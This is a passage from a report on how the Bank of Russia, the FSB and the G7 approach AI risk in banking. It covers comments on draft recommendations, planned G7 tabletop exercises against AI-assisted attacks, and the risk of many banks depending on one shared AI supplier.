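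The request about complaints staff is particularly good. If 40 customers a week complain that a chatbot misled them about fees, the staff who answer them will know before an auditor who looks at the model once a year.

The Bank of Russia also asked for specific measures that institutions could use in testing, and for examples of failure, because it thought the FSB's cases showed only success. That was not quite fair, since in one case a bank tested a machine-learning model, got poor results and kept its older, non-AI model. But the Bank of Russia was right that failures are instructive. The Recommendations contain no cases of success or failure, and would be better with a few examples of failure.

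According to DIGIT, the FSB's revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The Bank of Russia had raised three of these four subjects. The American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and many others also replied, so the overlap does not prove that the Bank of Russia influenced the revisions.

### The G7 and attacks that use AI

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies that does not include Russia, has been more concerned with criminals who use AI than with attacks on banks' own models. In a September 2025 statement, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the members' finance ministers and central bank governors, encouraged countries to monitor AI and work with companies and universities. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) noted that the statement was meant to raise awareness and did not set guidance or regulatory expectations.

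Concern about AI in finance grew in 2026. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned the G20 about frontier AI on 31 August (Bailey, 2026, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). The International Monetary Fund feared that an AI-assisted attack on a critical banking service could damage confidence in the financial system.

In October, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok and agreed to hold joint tabletop exercises, according to SecurityLab's *Большая семерка устраивает учения против боевых нейросетей* (2026). Officials will work through invented incidents without attacking any real system. Private banks may join some of the scenarios. The G7 had not announced dates or technical details by mid-October.

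SecurityLab reported that regulators suspect existing guidance does not cover every threat, though the G7 has not yet found it inadequate. The exercises are supposed to test the current procedures for responding to an attack, and the authorities will then revise them. A deputy governor of the Bank of England was blunter on 15 October, saying that financial institutions could no longer assume their defences would withstand attacks that use AI. He put more weight on how quickly a bank can resume work.

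The Bank of Russia advises each institution to test its own systems, whereas the FSB also suggests joint exercises with AI suppliers. Joint exercises could reveal a kind of weakness that the Recommendations do not help institutions find. Suppose 30 banks use the same supplier, and each bank's recovery plan relies on one of the supplier's engineers to restore the model. If the supplier has ten engineers, every plan may pass its own test, but when the service fails for all 30 banks at once, 20 will have to wait. Even a poor result in a joint exercise would not directly discredit the Recommendations, which are mainly about attacks on AI.
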